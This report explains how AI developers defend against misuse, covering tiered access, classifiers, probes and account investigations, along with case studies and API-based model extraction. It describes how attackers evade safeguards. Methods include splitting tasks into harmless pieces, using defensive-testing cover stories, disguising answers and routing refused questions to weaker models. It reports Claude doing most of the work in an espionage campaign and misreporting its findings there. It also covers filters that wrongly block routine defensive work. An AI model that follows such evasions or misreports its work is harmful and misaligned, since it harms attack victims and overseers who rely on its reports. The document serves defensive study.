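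Requiring a photo ID and a selfie makes it harder to use an invented identity, but does less to stop a front company with real employees. A patient attacker could register a firm and wait out the year, but finding certified testers and producing evidence of past work would be harder. A state could probably manage it, while an amateur would do better to look for someone who already has access and will share it.

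A vetted firm can also share its access through a product. If the product lets customers write prompts, they get the firm's tier without being vetted. Anthropic requires separate approval before a firm uses its access to serve customers, and skipping this step is grounds for removal. It accepts managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report.

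Attackers can also break into a vetted organization. The Forum suggests requiring users with enhanced access to follow good security practices, because otherwise attackers may reach the less restricted model through them. The risk grows with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access. With 50 members, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. With 200 members, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it is about 87%. The Red Team requirements for company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic are meant to reduce each member's risk. An intruder who gets in this way can use the model but doesn't have its weights, so the developer can cut off access once it notices.

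The hardest case is a vetted user who later decides to misuse the model. This person has a real name, a real job and a good record, so no identity check will catch them. Background checks, which the Red Team tier requires, only cover the past. The developer can detect the misuse only from its records of what the person does, and an attack on a client's network may look much like an authorized test.

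A government can order an organization to hand over its access. When Anthropic decides on applications for access, it considers this risk and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities to another use. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power to choose

A system that links real names to sensitive questions is useful for surveillance, and a leak could expose what a company's security team is working on. Wybitul raises this objection and suggests tools that analyze use without showing individual conversations to staff. Anthropic says that it logs every time a person views the retained data, doesn't train new Claude models on it, and almost always deletes it after 30 days. Customers have little means of checking these promises. Keeping the records in the customer's own cloud storage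 would address the objection better, but only eligible organizations will have that option. The Forum adds that access without detailed monitoring may be more appropriate for people who work with classified material. That protects their secrets but gives up the main defense against a vetted user who later decides to misuse the model.

Small defenders complain instead that they can't always qualify for access. Individuals can't apply for the Red Team tier, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may lack the company devices and certificates that a bank would already have. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates. Wybitul proposes manual approval for people in this position. Anthropic does let individual researchers and open-source maintainers get Defense Access.

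Anthropic also lets defenders benefit from the model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an exploit. The announcement also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The scanning service suits people who need their code checked, but not independent testers, whose job is to attack systems. Because a suggested patch shows where the flaw is, the service is safe only if customers scan code they own.

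The objection about power is harder to answer. Axios points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security business. The first Glasswing partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, while most of their smaller rivals had to wait. Anthropic shares decisions about top-tier access with the US government. This limits the company's power, but it may not reassure a hospital in a country on bad terms with the US.

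Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, specifically national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers against published tests. They also consider letting developers assign the tiers, which they judge fast but unverified, and having regulators set thresholds by law, which they judge authoritative but slow and coarse. Anthropic has itself suggested that an independent body might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body could publish the criteria and might hear appeals. The developer would still run the servers and enforce the tiers at each request, so someone would also have to check that the developer followed the rules.

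### Fine-tuning as a form of access

Fine-tuning through the developer's service changes the model, so it gives customers more power than asking the model questions does. The Forum suggests that developers screen customers and run classifiers over the data they submit. Depending on the results, developers can remove harmful examples, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer or reject the whole dataset.

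Screening fine-tuning data can't be enough, since even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Forum also suggests testing the model before and after fine-tuning to see whether it has become less safe or gained a suspicious new ability. This catches both accidental damage and sabotage if the tests cover the behavior that changed.

The developer's main advantage is that the fine-tuned model stays on its servers. Toh and Jain note that the developer can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and revoke access. It can also run separate classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, which the customer's training does not change.

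## Screening requests and answers as they happen

Developers also use classifiers to screen conversations as they happen, because a good enough jailbreak defeats refusal training, and checking who a user is doesn't reveal what they will ask next. Developers can retrain a classifier against a new jailbreak without changing the model itself.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a student uploads a journal article about a virus and asks a chatbot to explain the laboratory methods. A typical system handles the request in four steps:

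1. A classifier scores the request before the model answers. If the score is above a set threshold, the system stops here.
2. Otherwise the model starts to write, one token at a time.
3. A classifier scores the growing answer, after every token or every small batch of tokens.
4. If the score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off. If it never does, the student gets the whole answer.

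The first check has to cover more than what the student typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers also check files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected apps, so a paragraph in the journal article alone could trigger them.

The developer also has to decide what to do when a request or answer is flagged. Besides blocking the answer or calling in a human reviewer, it can modify the answer or end the session, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If the system falls back on a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 does, a student whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

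Scoring the answer during generation lets the user start reading at once, but the user keeps whatever appeared before the cutoff. The developer could avoid this by holding back each answer until the check is complete, but then every user would have a long wait.

### Prompted classifiers, trained classifiers and probes

The simplest classifier is an ordinary language model instructed to say whether a text is harmful. The Forum notes that even a plain yes-or-no instruction can be quite accurate. This kind of classifier is quick to set up, and the developer can change it by editing the instruction. But a second language model has to process every conversation, which adds delay and cost. If this model is as capable as the one it guards, it could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A smaller model is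 cheaper but tends to make more mistakes.

A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text until it gives a reliable probability of harm. Because it does only this job, it can be smaller and faster than a prompted model of similar accuracy. Google's ShieldGemma classifiers have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. Trained classifiers take more work to build than prompted models, and they may miss kinds of harm that the training examples didn't cover.

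A probe is a small classifier that works on the guarded model's activations instead of on text. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a small calculation. In the simplest version, it multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

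Probes add almost no delay and can sometimes detect a problem when the text looks harmless. However, a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers generally have to retrain it for each new version. Probes can also fail on text that differs from their training examples, a weakness that caused Google DeepMind considerable trouble.

### Training a classifier from written rules

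The best-documented trained classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. In the chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the harmful categories include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals, and the harmless categories include high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Without the harmless categories, a classifier could learn to flag chemistry in general.

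The researchers used these rules to produce training data. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the examples, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also prompted a model to invent new attacks and added harmless examples from outside contractors. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new data.

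Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier's task is harder because, at every token, it must predict from the partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. In use, a single high score ends the answer permanently, so they gradually shifted the training from judging each token's score separately to judging the highest score so far.

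The team first tested a prototype in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. For a prize of up to $15,000, the 183 active participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody succeeded in two months and more than 3,000 estimated hours of trying. One apparent success came from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product and made its resistance to attack less impressive.

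An improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was much more practical. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues report testing it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. The researchers add that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

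In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a classifier-guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all the questions, and Anthropic judged another's method to be borderline universal.

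Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real weapon-maker would have to find out by trying the instructions. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated them once it noticed a new method. These are fair points, but a serious attacker could spend much longer than a week.

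The programmer Simon Willison criticized the earlier bug bounty on his blog for counting only universal jailbreaks. He wrote that a method that works on some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues required a universal jailbreak because they were mainly worried about novices, who can't check an answer themselves and need reliable help at nearly every step. The best participant in the bounty got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. That is reassuring about novices, but Willison's objection has more force for a trained chemist, who may need help with only one or two steps.

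### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even at a false-alarm rate far below 0.38%. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of these are malicious. A filter that uses little compute catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower, more accurate classifier then examines only the flagged conversations, and keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

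| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap filter | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 90 | about 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real after the first stage, compared with about one in twelve after the second. If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, reviewing every alarm from the first stage would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing only the alarms that remain after the second stage would take about a dozen.

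The two-stage arrangement also saves computing. Suppose the second check uses 1,000 times as much computing per conversation as the first. Running the second check on every conversation would then take about 500 times as much computing as running the first on every conversation and the second on only the 100,000 or so that are flagged.

Developers can let the first stage flag generously, because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing, while one at the last stage denies a user an answer. A miss at the first stage is worse than a false alarm, since the five malicious conversations that got past the first filter never reach the second check. The second stage also has to make different mistakes from the first. If the same harmless wording triggered both, the second stage would also flag far more than 1% of the harmless conversations that the first had flagged.

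Even after two stages of screening, eleven of every twelve flagged conversations in this example are harmless. Screening this accurate may be good enough for withholding an answer, but it is poor grounds for closing an account.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's next system uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the older design and found two. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model piece it together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier that saw only the answer would not flag it.

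Such tricks make the model less capable, which provides some protection. On GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

To counter the disguises, the team replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which scores each answer together with the request that led to it. This worked better but needed 50% more computing than the older design. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so the larger one processed only about 10% of the traffic. In the final system, a probe replaces the smaller classifier. When the probe's score is high, a trained classifier also examines the conversation, and the system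 combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

The probe had to score every token as it arrived, but its training labels applied to whole conversations. Two answers can begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give those sentences intermediate harm scores. The researchers made the training concentrate on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

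The probe and the trained classifier tended to make different mistakes, more so than two trained classifiers did, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone. OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two stages, but the first only detects whether a conversation is about biology.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

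| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

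The clearest result is the drop in compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but it starts from a rate of 0.38% that comes from the small 2025 sample. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

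The vulnerability counts are too low to rank the newer systems. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the newer designs are better as a group. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, although the researchers changed the questions and prizes between some of the tests.

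Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters didn't find one for the system with the small first-stage classifier either. But experts working outside the bounty program broke that system with automated tools and a lot of effort, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. A bug bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped attacker can do.

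### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash and screened only users' messages, not the model's replies. Their biggest difficulty was long inputs, because a user can give Gemini a codebase of around a million tokens with one harmful request somewhere in it. A probe that averages its scores over the entire text dilutes the signal from that request until it is undetectable.

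Training on long texts solved this but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead redesigned the probe to average over windows of ten tokens and use the highest result, so a short harmful passage stands out however much harmless text surrounds it. The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier.

| | Averaging probe | Improved probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
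|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long texts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The improved probe does about as well as the language model on the first four rows, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Every method does badly on the last row. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense, and they cite researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible.

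Combining the probe with a language model worked best here too. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

These rates come from test sets, so they don't show how well the deployed system performs. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate would flag many ordinary requests. At 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.7% would mean about 700,000 false alarms. To account for this, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the probe's threshold.

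### Why biology is easier to screen than hacking

Screening works best when harmful requests are distinctive and few honest users need the same help. Requests for detailed instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen come fairly close to meeting both conditions. A developer can block the whole subject and inconvenience only a small group of scientists, some of whom can get access through a verification program.

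Misuse is much harder to screen for in cybersecurity. A company's security team and an intruder both scan networks for weak points and write code to test whether a flaw can be exploited. Their requests also resemble ordinary coding requests, which are far more common. In the DeepMind tests, the improved probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. For the prompted language model, the ratio was more than forty to one.

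Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any output, to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive. It says it applies this charge only to the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, which as of September 2026 included biology but not cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity probably also has more attackers to catch, because people can make money from hacking. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting that people who could profit from cyberattacks will be motivated to get around its safeguards.

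Fable 5 has a strict cyber classifier. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it covers most steps of an attack, including reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the network). In an internal test that included no attempts to evade the classifiers, they prevented any progress on such tasks. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests.

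The screening caused false alarms for defenders. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that terms central to routine defensive work, such as "CVE", the label for entries in the public catalog of known software flaws, often triggered the switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's 5% figure is the upper limit on the share of sessions with any switch, justified or not, though the practitioner described it as a false-positive rate. Even if few sessions overall are switched, a security tester could have a large share of their sessions switched.

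At launch, Fable 5's biology filter was so broad that it caught questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, spelled out the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and students asking about cells should now rarely notice the filter.

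Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so in August 2026 Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. No classifier can solve this dual-use problem from the wording alone.

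False-alarm rates depend heavily on how much a filter covers. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of requests under rules about weapons. At launch, Fable 5's filters also covered nearly all of biology and most offensive security work, and they diverted up to 5% of sessions. The first rate is per request and the second is per session, but the gap is so large that the wider scope is probably the main reason for it.

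### Harmless pieces of a harmful task

When an attacker splits a project into innocent-looking questions, a classifier may flag none of them. The Forum mentions this weakness for prompted classifiers, but trained classifiers and probes have it too.

Scoring the whole conversation helps if its messages eventually add up to something visibly malicious. Kramár and colleagues tested this with artificial conversations that began harmlessly and became openly malicious over several turns. The improved probe missed 26% of them, about three times its miss rate for short attacks, and the prompted language model missed 14%. These were still the easier cases, because every conversation eventually became openly malicious.

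If an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces and the conversation never looks harmful, lowering the filter's threshold helps only by blocking harmless requests as well. In biology that can be acceptable, since a filter that restricts all of virology will catch some of the pieces. But many of the pieces of a cyberattack are everyday programming tasks, such as explaining a network log or writing a script that copies files, and no developer could block them all and still sell a coding assistant. An attacker can also put each piece in a new conversation or send it from a different account, so a filter that scores one conversation at a time would never score two of the pieces together.

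## Finding and stopping abusers across accounts and over time

A developer that keeps records of conversations can later compare them across days and accounts, and piece together a harmful task that an attacker split up to get past the classifiers. This is slower than real-time screening and takes more human work, but it can draw on everything an account has done.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who bought goods for Russian government and defense-industry customers. The user asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and each request looked ordinary. The purpose was clear from the user's briefings for a director, which described shipping the goods through a third country to get around European trade controls.

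### From stored conversations to a suspect

A developer can narrow millions of conversations down to one suspect in five steps:

1. It stores each request and answer with the time, the account and the network address.
2. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, then a summary of everything the account did that week. The pieces of a split task can come together in the second summary.
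3. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings. If 200 new accounts all ask for angry comments about the same politician, they end up in one group.
4. Investigators check what else the accounts have in common, such as a payment card or a habit of working at the same hours.
5. A person reads the relevant conversations and judges what the users are doing.

The fourth step depends on small clues. Anthropic found that logins to one account, which had a randomly generated email address, came through proxies (computers that relay traffic and hide its origin) that a banned group of accounts had also used. It also connected about 70 fake news sites to a single account, and through it to a French advertising agency, partly because the sites shared hosting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of users who posed as consultants in Hong Kong but wrote their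 prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

These clues are weak individually and stronger together, but not as strong as they seem, because someone who just wants privacy may use both a proxy and a disposable email address.

Some evidence comes from outside the developer's records. Anthropic found a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links a set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) treats two groups of fake accounts on X as a single network partly because both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

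### Choosing a response

Most alarms are false, so the response should depend on how good the evidence is. A warning does little harm to an honest user, but an attacker who receives one learns that someone is watching. A temporary restriction, such as a lower limit on requests, gives investigators time. A ban stops the account at once but can badly hurt an innocent customer whose product runs on the model.

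Banning an intruder's account doesn't remove him from the network he broke into. The developer therefore has to notify the victim, who can change passwords and look for back doors. It can also report the case to the authorities, who can do things a company can't, such as search a building.

Other developers need to know about abusers as well, because abusers often combine models. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude posed as over 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Other companies' models edited the profile pictures and suggested replies for human workers. The prompts looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed how the studio deceived its users and made money from them. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps got through app store reviews.

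Intent is often impossible to prove, so a developer may act on a simpler violation. Anthropic banned two researchers who were using Claude to design or modify toxins in state-supported programs. Its stated reason was that they had used Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic withheld their names because they were working scientists and it did not claim they meant harm.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

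In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

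The operators built an attack program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The program divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

In one example, a person chose the target and Claude scanned its systems, found a flaw and wrote code to exploit it. After a person approved the attack, Claude broke in and explored the internal network. This took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did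 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude also made the operators' job harder by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

The cover story worked long enough to get the campaign started, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say which signal exposed the campaign, but the pace is a likely candidate. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign went unnoticed.

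The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, which limited the damage but could have alerted the operators while investigators were still looking for other accounts. It also notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. These measures could not undo the successful break-ins, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams.

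Security practitioners criticized the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers' techniques were all off the shelf and detectable with existing tools. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organizations it has information-sharing agreements with. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks.

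Ordinary tools often work, so their use is a weak reason to doubt the break-ins. The 80% to 90% figure is more doubtful, because Anthropic inferred it from the timing and volume of requests and published no method that others could check. Anthropic's 2026 report lists domains and network addresses for several operations, which partly answers the complaint about indicators.

### A propagandist, an activist and a thief

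In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Read together with the user's other reports, the refused request and the editing job gave OpenAI a view of an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. That scale is based on the user's own claims, some of which matched posts OpenAI found. The posts against Takaichi drew almost no attention.

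According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist in 2026 ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys. The activist was harder to identify because they had no account of their own to ban and rotated the keys so that their requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. They got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and used stolen and leaked records to build a site where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement by name. Banning an account whose key has been stolen also cuts off the victim, so the developer has to work out which requests are whose and get the owner to replace the key.

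Google also gets evidence from the victims of attacks. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) says that the company's threat reports combine records of Gemini misuse with investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. Those investigations can cover attacks that used other companies' models. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who took over an organization's cloud servers and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials. The whole campaign took less than six hours.

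### Why delay matters more for some abuses

Stored records are most useful when an abuser still needs the model after the developer notices. The table shows how a ban after 24 hours would have affected six cases, assuming for simplicity that each abuser used the model at a constant rate. ITPro described the credential theft, and Anthropic reported the other five cases.

| What the model helped with | How long it took | Share of the help still to come after one day |
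|---|---|---|
| Activist's campaign against European political groups | About a month | 97% |
| Attacks made with one stolen API key | About three weeks | 95% |
| Attacks on about thirty AI companies | About four days | 75% |
| Theft of login tokens for more than 40 organizations | About 34 hours | 29% |
| Mass theft of login credentials | Under six hours | None |
| Grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | About an hour | None |

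An answer that contains dangerous knowledge is like the last row, because the user needs the model only briefly and then keeps the text. If a developer cuts its detection time from ten days to one, someone running a month-long intrusion loses nine more days of the model's help, but the change doesn't affect someone who copied a protocol on the first afternoon.

Late detection can still help if the harm takes time to prepare. Someone with a protocol for growing a pathogen has weeks or months of laboratory work ahead, and the police may stop them before they finish. But this requires that the developer know who the user is and that the authorities in the user's country want to act. Neither is likely when the user is a state laboratory connecting through a proxy.

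Real-time screening therefore matters most for biology, which is also where it works best. Hacking is harder to screen for, and the records are more useful there, but intrusions are getting shorter. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviewed suspicious accounts once a day could have missed the entire break-in.

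### Patching a jailbreak

Developers learn of new jailbreaks from bounty hunters, outside researchers and their own monitoring. Researchers usually report a jailbreak privately, as they would a software flaw, because publishing it before the developer fixes it would let anyone copy it.

The developer first reproduces the jailbreak and checks how many kinds of harmful request it works on. It can block the exact wording within hours, but an attacker can get around the block by rephrasing. A more lasting fix is to retrain the classifier on many variants of the jailbreak, then check that the new version doesn't block too many ordinary conversations. The developer can also add the jailbreak to the tests it runs on later models.

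The developer can also search stored records for people who used the same method before anyone reported it. The patch affects only future answers, so this search is the only way to find out who has already received a harmful one.

Some methods of abuse can't be blocked without also blocking legitimate users. For example, a classifier that blocked requests using the GTG-1002 operators' cover story would also block real security testers, so a trusted access program is a better solution. Anthropic's 2026 report reaches the same conclusion about advanced biology.

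### Users the developer can't see

None of this retrospective work is possible for business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, which leave the developer with only its real-time blocks.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. An investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent their traffic through US servers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers were less careful with their own work, for which they used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts.

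Resellers create a different problem, because many people share one account. The grant application in the table came through a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A summary of that account's activity would mix the virologist's work with everyone else's. Legitimate cloud companies also resell access to models. They may be the only ones who know who the customer is, so the developer needs their help to investigate.

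Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes Google's warning about "LLMJacking", in which criminals resell unauthorized access to powerful models through underground proxy services.

### The cost to privacy

Developers could close some of these gaps by storing more conversations for longer. Under Anthropic's 30-day limit for its most capable models, an attacker who spreads a task over three months leaves at most a third of it on record at any time, unless the company keeps summaries or alerts for longer.

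But investigators also read about the work of people who have done nothing dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic also notes that researchers accidentally tell the model secrets that are useful for defense, and that developers can see things governments can't. This is a reason to share findings with governments, but it also makes the records an attractive source of intelligence. Users have little say in what a company considers threatening enough to pass on.

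### After the ban

The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of the ban. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its users still reached Claude through zero-retention partners. The platform also began sending biology questions to models with looser safeguards, and an automated test raised an error if a question that Claude would refuse was sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator presented it as a fix for a model that refused too much.

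Abusers who can't use the best model sometimes use a weaker one. A researcher who planned to adapt bird flu to mammals spent weeks working with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judges that these older models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

Other abusers run models on computers they control, so no AI developer has any record of the conversations. The Chinese operation that OpenAI uncovered ran open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. ITPro reports that another China-linked group, which attacked US medical facilities, hosted a local model on cloud systems it had broken into.

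It is therefore hard to say what share of abuse this monitoring catches. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but nobody knows how many it missed. The same report describes a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

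## Copying a model through its answers

Some customers collect a model's answers in bulk so they can copy the model. One technique, extraction, is to calculate some of the model's actual weights from its outputs. Another, distillation, is to train a new model on those outputs, which produces only an approximate copy with different weights.

### What extraction has recovered

Until 2024, researchers had extracted only small, simple networks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) then recovered the last layer of two commercial models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, through the ordinary API.

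To choose the next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It gets these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by its last layer, which is a table of weights. The length of the list is the model's width.

A hypothetical model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two would give three scores with each answer. If each set of scores is plotted as a point in space, all the points lie on one plane, so after a few answers an attacker can tell that the width is two. Real models have tens of thousands of tokens and a width in the thousands, but the same algebra works. Researchers used slightly more than 2,048 sets of scores from an open model to find its width of 2,048 to within one. The calculation also gives the last layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. In the three-token example, the attacker learns which plane the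 scores lie on, but not which axes the model uses on it.

OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a reference token, and repeated this until they had the whole list of scores.

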